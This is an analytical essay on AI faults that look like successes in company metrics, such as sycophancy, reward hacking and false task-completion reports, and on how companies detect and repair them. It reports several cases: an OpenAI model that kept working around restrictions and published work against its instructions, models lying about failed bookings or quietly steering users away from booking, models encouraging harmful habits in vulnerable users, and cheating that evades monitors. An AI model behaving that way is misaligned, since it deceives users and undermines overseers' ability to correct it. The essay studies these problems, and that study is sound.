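| Coding agents' false successes | Tasks completed | Developers, when the code failed | Often minutes for one task | No known change to how products count tasks |
| GM's ignition switch | None, but GM saved the cost of a repair | Drivers, then a family's lawyers | About 2 years for new cars, over 9 for a recall | The recall covered 2.6 million cars |
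| OxyContin's 12-hour claim | Revenue | Patients and doctors, in complaints | None by 2016, after 20 years | – |

The figures that made a change look good seldom led anyone to fix it. Bing is a partial exception, because its gains were large enough to puzzle people. Kohavi and colleagues write that each odd result in their paper took weeks to months of work to explain. Facebook's rules against clickbait are another partial exception, because their effect on activity figures looked unfavourable at first and favourable later.

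Staff often knew about a fault long before the company acted. A Facebook employee warned about angry reactions in 2017, and a GM manager wanted the switch fixed in 2005. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an early warning at OpenAI in 2020, when the companion app Replika ran on the company's language model. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, found that the model sometimes gave disturbing advice to people with suicidal thoughts. She later said that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

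OpenAI did act in the Replika case. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Losing one customer probably cost OpenAI much less than making ChatGPT less engaging would have. By late 2025, OpenAI was planning to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT.

### Ridicule works faster when there is a version to restore

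Public mockery produced the fastest company-wide repair in the table, but that repair was also easy because OpenAI could edit GPT-4o's instructions the same night and restore the previous version within about a day. People joked about the goblins too, but that fault took months to trace because no single update had caused it.

Bad publicity did even less to change OxyContin's 12-hour claim, which Purdue had a strong commercial reason to defend.

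Users also need to know that a product has changed before they can blame the change. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle and later admitted that it had said too little about it in the release notes. It promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. This should help users who notice strange answers connect them with a new version.

### Companies act on experiments when the repair pays

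The best examples of cases where long experiments supported a fix are Facebook's notifications and YouTube's tabloid-style videos. In both cases, people eventually used the product more after the change, so the company had a commercial reason to keep it.

Other experiments did less to prompt a fix. Meta ended Project Mercury. It could hardly have acted on the project's early results without losing users. In the "bad for the world" experiment, Facebook released the version that didn't reduce sessions.

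Facebook lost no activity when it stopped counting angry reactions, so a company doesn't always need to wait for a long-run gain before making a fix.

### Separate tests find more, but repairs can wear off

A separate test can expose flattery even if users still like it. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy after the GPT-4o episode. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had already begun working on them, so the public reaction seems to have sped up that work.

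Anthropic made progress on a related fault, sycophancy, without a public scandal of that kind. It prepared training data on giving guidance for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in relationship advice half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved in other areas too. Users' ratings gave the company little reason to do this, since Sharma and colleagues had found that potentially disempowering conversations got more thumbs-up than average. The improvement doesn't cover everything in that study, because a chatbot can write all of someone's messages to a partner without being sycophantic.

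A test run by outsiders may not lead to a fix. The academics who audited companion apps had no power over them. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes METR's trouble with cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, a fault that only the developer could remove.

Even a successful repair may not survive the next model. In the data from Williams and colleagues, the rate of hateful answers in ChatGPT went up, down and up again:

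| Model (reasoning version) | Hateful answers per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0 |

Someone who stopped checking at GPT-5.2 would have thought OpenAI had removed half of the problem. It isn't clear whether a deliberate repair or some other change caused the fall.

Rates of misbehaviour also drift while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time on ChatGPT than between that model and the next. Changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this. The largest changes tended to occur between models, so the tripling of calculator hacking probably wasn't just drift, but a small improvement in the weeks after a repair could easily be drift.

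### Lawsuits can matter before a verdict

The cases against GM and Meta forced the companies to disclose information and ended in changes they had resisted for years. Other legal defeats led to less change. Purdue pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading people about addiction but kept defending its 12-hour claim. The Los Angeles jury awarded damages against Meta and YouTube, but the verdict didn't require either company to redesign anything.

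A lawsuit may also influence a company long before a court decides it. After Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. But the lawsuit did not cause everything that followed, since Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had already presented work on protecting vulnerable users to colleagues in June.

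### The faults that nobody exposes

These cases are a poor guide to how often companies fix failures that register as successes in their metrics. The cases are known because something exposed them, such as a leak, a lawsuit, a research paper or widespread user complaints, and that exposure also makes a fix more likely.

Suppose AI products contain 100 such faults and the public learns of 20:

| All figures invented | Faults | Repaired | Share repaired |
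|---|---|---|---|
| Known to the public | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Unknown to the public | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Total | 100 | 16 | 16% |

A researcher who collects the known cases will find that companies repaired 60% of them, although companies repaired only 16% of all faults. If the public learned of only 10 faults, and the repair rates for known and unknown faults stayed the same, the overall share would be 10.5%. Studying the known cases more carefully won't reveal the overall share, because it also depends on the faults the public doesn't know about.

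The bias could run the other way if companies quietly repaired most of their faults and only the neglected ones became scandals. In this example, they would have to repair more than 60% of the unknown faults. That is plausible for crashes, which companies routinely fix without telling anyone. It is less likely for faults that improve the metrics, since the company may not know they exist.

The speed of repair is also misleading, because the most obvious faults are both the most likely to become known and the quickest to get a response. OpenAI appears often in the table partly because it publishes accounts of its mistakes. PolyBuzz and Talkie, which had the highest rates of manipulative goodbyes, appear only because academics tested them.

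Companies can reduce this bias by searching a random sample of conversations instead of waiting for complaints. Anthropic's study of guidance started with 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, or about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A search like this can find faults that users enjoyed, but someone still has to decide what to look for. It can also miss very rare faults. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A sample of 1 million would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

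### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI favours iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages and learning from their use. It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where this approach worked fairly well.

The company had given some staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI's existing tests hadn't revealed the problem, so it paused access and made several changes:

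- It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.
- It built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. Checks on single actions had missed cases in which a series of acceptable steps led to an unacceptable result.
- It gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged those they missed to be minor. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

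Users could see these failures. In one case, the model told its user that it was working around a restriction. Anyone reading that would know something had gone wrong, but they could easily miss flattery.

Even this problem might not have shown up in a count of completed tasks. A model that gets around a restriction can finish work that a more obedient one would return unfinished, so the fault could have looked like an improvement. OpenAI found it because the company was monitoring how the model worked as well as what it achieved.

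A limited number of users also tried the GPT-4o update first, and they liked it. Starting small limits the damage from a fault, but it doesn't help a company recognise a fault that users like.

A pause also cannot undo everything that has happened. The long-running model had published some of its work outside OpenAI, against its instructions. OpenAI withdrew the work quickly, but other people had already seen and used it.

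### Whether patching failures is enough

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for the pause and for describing it so frankly, but objected to how the company resumed. Mowshowitz thinks the underlying fault is that the model puts finishing its task above its instructions and what the user wants. Better monitoring catches the resulting behaviour but doesn't remove the tendency. Mowshowitz argues that iteration can work if a company uses each failure to find and fix the cause, but that repeatedly patching the latest symptom lets the danger build up.

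OpenAI's evidence largely fails to answer this objection. The replay showed that the safeguards caught more bad actions, but not that the model attempted fewer. OpenAI says its training kept the model aligned for longer, but gives no figures for how often the model still tried to get around restrictions. Mowshowitz also doubts that forgetting instructions was the real problem, since a model that deliberately evades a restriction presumably hasn't forgotten it.

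Developers often need to see symptoms before they can find a cause. The goblins are a small example, since OpenAI found the reward signal responsible only after they had increased a second time. The investigation also gave OpenAI's researchers new tools for tracing odd behaviour to its source. If OpenAI had refused to release anything until it understood every quirk, it might never have collected enough examples to find the cause.

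This reply justifies temporary patches, as long as the search for a cause continues. Suppressing GPT-5.5's goblins with an instruction was good enough because the habit was harmless. A similar patch would be much harder to defend for a model that evades restrictions, because one missed failure could do serious damage.

Tests built from past failures can cover only failures that somebody noticed, so they also have the selection problem when users like the fault. A company could have staff examine a random sample of the sessions that users rated highly during a limited release and turn the faults they find into tests before more people get access.

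## Whether more capable models make these faults harder to catch

If a company repairs only the faults it notices, the others remain, and two essays argue that AI will make this problem worse. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, predicts that machine learning will make goals that people can measure much easier to reach than goals they can't. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that training AI on human approval hides problems from the people who would otherwise fix them.

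Both essays are mainly about AI catastrophes, but their reasoning also applies to a chatbot that flatters its users. Later experiments support parts of this reasoning. The lower rates of some faults in newer models are evidence against it, although those faults may be either less common or better hidden.

### The argument and its premises

Christiano gives the example of an election. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning widens the gap between the two tasks because it can try far more messages than a person can. Christiano expects people to cope "for a while" by improving their measures and restricting the worst abuses, until the systems become too complex for people to do this unaided.

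Wentworth imagines an executive who pays software developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the software fails silently. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but the customers are no better off.

Together, the essays rely on five premises:

1. Companies train and choose models using things they can measure, such as approval.
2. Some bad behaviour scores well on those measures.
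3. Harder optimisation produces more of it.
4. The faults that remain are increasingly ones that people overlook.
5. People get better at spotting faults more slowly than models get better at making them convincing.

All five claims are empirical. GPT-4o's flattery and Meta's experiment with hearts are good evidence for the first two, while the other three are about trends. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* adds that Christiano's argument depends on the bias towards measurable goals being much stronger in AI than in people and institutions.

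The fourth premise is partly arithmetic. Suppose a product has 100 faults, of which 30 are hidden, and the company repairs 60 of the visible ones. The hidden share rises from 30% to 75%, but there are still 30 hidden faults and the product is better. The number of hidden faults grows only if new ones appear or if a repair turns visible faults into hidden ones, as happened when the developers silenced the error messages.

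Wentworth thinks training on human feedback makes faults harder to catch even in weak models, because people systematically overlook some mistakes and the training reinforces those mistakes. In one early experiment, an AI controlling a robotic hand learned to put the hand in front of a ball so that it looked to a human observer as if it was grasping the ball.

A commenter on the essay objected that training on feedback fixes some problems and hides others, so how well trial and error works depends on the balance between the two. Wentworth replied that companies will fix the noticeable problems even without help from safety researchers. That is a reason for researchers to work on something else, but it doesn't show that the hidden problems outweigh the fixed ones. *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) adds that people's choices affect how well trial and error will work.

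### How harder optimisation widens the gap

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can be trained to raise a reward score before its answers get worse. They used a large preference model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller preference models to imitate it. They then trained language models from the GPT-3 series to score highly on one of the small models, and used the large one to grade the answers.

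The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

- *R* is the large model's score, which stands for true quality. It is zero before this training begins.
- *d* is how far training has moved the language model from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two sets of probabilities are.
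- *α* reflects how much quality training gains at first.
- *β* reflects how quickly errors in the reward signal eat into that gain.
- log is the natural logarithm.

The peak is where the slope, $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, equals zero. This gives

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d_{\text{peak}}) = \beta\, d_{\text{peak}}$$

Quality falls back to zero at $e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is always about 2.7 times the peak distance. Any further training leaves the model worse than when it started.

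| Distance *d* (α = 1, all figures invented) | Quality with a weaker reward model (β = 0.5) | Quality with a better reward model (β = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 1.23 | 1.78 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 1.70 |
| 9 | −0.89 | 1.09 |

With the weaker reward model, quality peaks at a distance of 2.7 and returns to zero at 7.4. With the better one, it peaks at 4.5. A company that watched only the reward signal would see steady improvement with either reward model.

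Larger reward models had a lower *β* in the experiments, so more training was safe with them. Making the language model larger didn't make the problem worse. Quality peaked at almost the same distance for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between the two scores was nearly the same. This is evidence against a simple link between capability and gaming, but it comes from only two sizes of a very old model. Gao and colleagues warned that the formula might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward signal.

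*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model.

It also suggests that collecting new preferences during training and updating the reward model would help. If training covers the same distance in *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula predicts a gain of $\beta d \log k$. In the weaker column, four rounds would raise quality at a distance of 6 from 0.62 to about 4.8. This assumes that *α* and *β* stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

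Collecting new preference data wouldn't stop flattery, though. It corrects a reward model's mistakes about what people like, but people may like an answer that is bad for them. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment doesn't cover this difference between what people choose and what they want.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that more capable systems often gamed their rewards more. They wrote nine flawed rewards for simulated tasks such as directing traffic, responding to an epidemic and giving insulin to a diabetic patient. They varied the AI's capability, mainly by changing the size of its neural network. The true goal suffered in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the AI's behaviour changed suddenly at a certain size.

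In one traffic task, the goal was a short average commute but the reward was a high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the others slightly, while larger ones stopped it on the slip road. If 19 cars travel at 50 km/h while one merges at 40, the average speed is 49.5 km/h. If the merging car stops and the others speed up to 60, the average rises to 57, even though the stopped car never completes its commute.

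A company that had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning. Average speed and commute time may also be correlated in ordinary traffic, so a strong past correlation between a metric and a goal doesn't show that the metric is safe to optimise.

Greater capability didn't cause this harm in the other four cases. In a video game, the model was rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true goal was a high score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more. Pan and colleagues chose flawed rewards on purpose, so we can't infer from five out of nine how often greater capability causes this harm in real products.

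### Whether wrong answers become more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then paid people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The table shows how often the judges accepted a wrong result as correct.

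| Task | Reward signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Preference model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | General preference model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but it was hardly more likely to be correct. On the reading task, the trained models invented more believable evidence. On the programming task, their wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test the evaluators wrote. One program that did so passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but that model's wrong programs typically failed the evaluator's first test.

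A later review by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how far the original findings apply to ordinary training. They found that the software had cut the reading passages so short that the model couldn't have known the right answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward model didn't see the passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but couldn't check it.

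Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for the general preference model and switched to a newer language model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the gaming disappeared. When they kept the newer model but put the short passages back, accuracy stayed close to chance and the gaming still didn't return. The original result therefore seems fragile. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain models on the other two setups, though they found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

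The models that Wen and colleagues trained did mislead evaluators, but it is now doubtful that normal training would have produced such models. The reward model was mistakenly not shown the passage, so it could judge only how convincing an answer sounded. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness and rates the answer is in much the same position. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general danger, and say that optimising for user feedback has already caused this problem in real products.

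### A harmful habit that affects 2% of users

A chatbot's fault can also go unnoticed if it appears only with users who like it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from simulated users. In one experiment, the users discussed personal problems such as the temptation to take drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise the 2% from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while behaving well with everyone else.

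The new behaviour would barely change the average thumbs-up rate. Suppose it raises the rate from 30% to 90% among the 2% of users who are vulnerable and changes nothing for the rest. The overall rate rises by 1.2 percentage points, which looks like an ordinary improvement. Someone who read 100 random conversations would find about two with a vulnerable user and might attribute them to chance.

Standard tests didn't catch the behaviour either. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's. Adding safety examples to the training improved the test scores but did little to stop the behaviour, so the model looked safer than it was.

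Another attempted repair replaced a visible fault with a less visible one, as Wentworth feared. In a travel-booking task, the model had learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through. The researchers used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the model began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. Users will eventually discover that they have no ticket, but they may never suspect that the model steered them into staying at home.

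The researchers decided which simulated users would reward harm, so the experiment shows only that a model can learn through training to find such users if they exist. They also didn't show that the problem grows with capability. It appeared in an 8-billion-parameter model and others with up to 27 billion, all much weaker than today's chatbots. Wen's and Williams's experiments therefore show how faults can become hidden, but not that faults become better hidden as models improve.

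### Newer models reverse their opinions less often

The best independent evidence against the pessimistic view comes from Jiang and colleagues, who gave 17 models the same test of sycophancy. They asked each model 30 times whether something, such as a particular health habit, was good or bad, and kept the question if the model took the same side at least 80% of the time. In a new conversation, the user expressed the opposite preference without giving a reason. The model failed if it changed sides.

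Failure rates ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral 7B. Twelve of the models also have scores on LMArena, which are based on users' votes between models' answers. The higher-scoring ones changed sides much less, so a model evidently doesn't need this kind of sycophancy to be popular.

Newer models aren't always better, however. GPT-4.1-mini changed sides in 6.7% of its answers, while the three newer GPT models must have averaged at least about 11%, since all five GPT models averaged 12% and none exceeded 17.5%.

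The classifiers that Jiang and colleagues trained to spot these reversals worked better on some model families than on others. A score of 50% would be no better than guessing.

| Model family | Answers that changed sides | Best classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 40% | 88% |
| Qwen | 35% | 69% |
| Gemma | 30% | 69% |
| GPT | 12% | 65% |
| Gemini | 11% | 65% |

The reversals were hardest to catch in the two model families that changed sides least, perhaps partly because the classifiers had fewer failures to learn from. The lower frequency probably matters more than the difficulty of detection. Even if every reversal by the GPT models went unnoticed, that would be only 12% of answers. A classifier would have to catch 70% of the Mistral models' reversals to bring the unnoticed ones down to that level.

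### What companies' own figures show

In OpenAI's figures, newer models misbehave less in some ways and more in others. Flattery fell between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and overall deception fell between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 then asked for needless confirmation less often than GPT-5.2, but it lied about tools and encouraged emotional reliance more often. Williams and colleagues' study of deployment simulation found that the two models misbehaved about equally often in many other categories. The study's data exclude business accounts, the Codex coding agent and conversations with attached files, so they provide little evidence about the long tasks that companies now give to agents.

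OpenAI's deception figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are not comparable. GPT-5.2's rate of 1.6% covers every kind of deception, while GPT-5.4's rate of about 0.2% covers only lies about tools. Lying about tools tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 when measured the same way for both models, but comparing the two published rates would suggest a large fall in deception.

Other evidence is mixed too. Anthropic reduced sycophancy in relationship advice between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but METR detected unusually frequent cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. Rates in real use also depend on the users, which may explain part of the 2025 rise in potentially disempowering conversations in Claude.ai feedback data.

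Overall, the figures don't show that faults become more common as models improve. Sycophancy has fallen on several tests, which suggests that companies can reduce a fault once they measure it. Lying about tools and cheating on coding tasks have sometimes increased, perhaps because newer models get more chances to do both.

### Whether better reviewers keep up

More capable models also make better reviewers, which is the main reason to doubt the fifth premise. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models tolerated more optimisation, and GPT-6 Astra caught most of the false claims made by coding agents. But it did much worse without a list of common kinds of false claim, so even a capable reviewer benefits from knowing what to look for.

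In the 2024 experiments with simulated users, AI judges recognised open encouragement of drug use or violence, but often missed subtler problems such as discouraging a traveller from booking. When Williams and colleagues let one of their models write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. A reviewer looking for an admission of bad intent would therefore rarely have found one.

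Such reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion from it. Still, a monitor that relies on a model's stated reasons could become less effective even if the model misbehaves as often as before.

### Telling fewer faults from better-hidden ones

Frequency, severity and detectability can change independently. A model that makes half as many mistakes isn't safer if each does three times as much harm. Severity matters more as AI takes on longer jobs, because one false report can now cover a whole day of work rather than a single answer. An incident like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, hardly changes the number of faults per 100,000 answers.

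Detectability affects the measured rate directly. Let *f* be the share of answers with a fault, *s* the share of faulty answers that a monitor flags, and *a* the share of sound answers it flags by mistake. The share it flags overall is

$$m = f s + (1-f)\,a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \frac{m-a}{s-a}$$

| All figures invented | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged (*m*) | 0.8% | 0.5% |
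| Faulty answers flagged (*s*) | 60% | 30% |
| Sound answers flagged by mistake (*a*) | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| True share of faulty answers (*f*) | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The company sees flagged answers fall by more than a third, although the newer model is as faulty as the older one. Using the same monitor for both models doesn't solve this, because the newer model's faults may be harder for that monitor to recognise.

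To estimate *s*, the company can plant answers with known faults among ordinary ones and count how many the monitor flags. It has to repeat this for each new model, and it can't plant only faults that the monitor caught in the past, since those are the easy ones and would make the monitor look better than it is.

Planted faults can also be too artificial to test a detector well. Earlier researchers tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when it saw a certain trigger. The detector scored 99.3%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Wen and colleagues tried the same kind of detector on a model they had trained with human feedback, and it did little better than guessing. A company that had tested the detector only on the deliberately flawed model would have trusted it far too much.

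A more realistic test would use a model that learned its fault much as a commercial chatbot might. Anthropic describes a model that researchers trained to exploit the errors of reward models, a habit related to sycophancy. People who question the model without access to its inner workings have trouble discovering this aim. Because the researchers know the aim, they can compare ways of finding it.

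Companies can also measure persuasiveness by repeating the human evaluation from Wen and colleagues' experiment with each new model. Suppose an older model gets 20% of a set of questions wrong and people accept 40% of its wrong answers, so they are misled 8% of the time. If a newer model gets 10% wrong but people accept 70% of those answers, they are misled 7% of the time, almost as often as before, even though the error rate has halved.

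This works best for facts and code, where someone can establish the right answer in advance. Flattery about a business plan is harder to test because there is no established right answer, but an expert could write plans that each contain one fatal flaw. The company could then count how often the chatbot points out the flaw and how often people who read its answer still want to invest.
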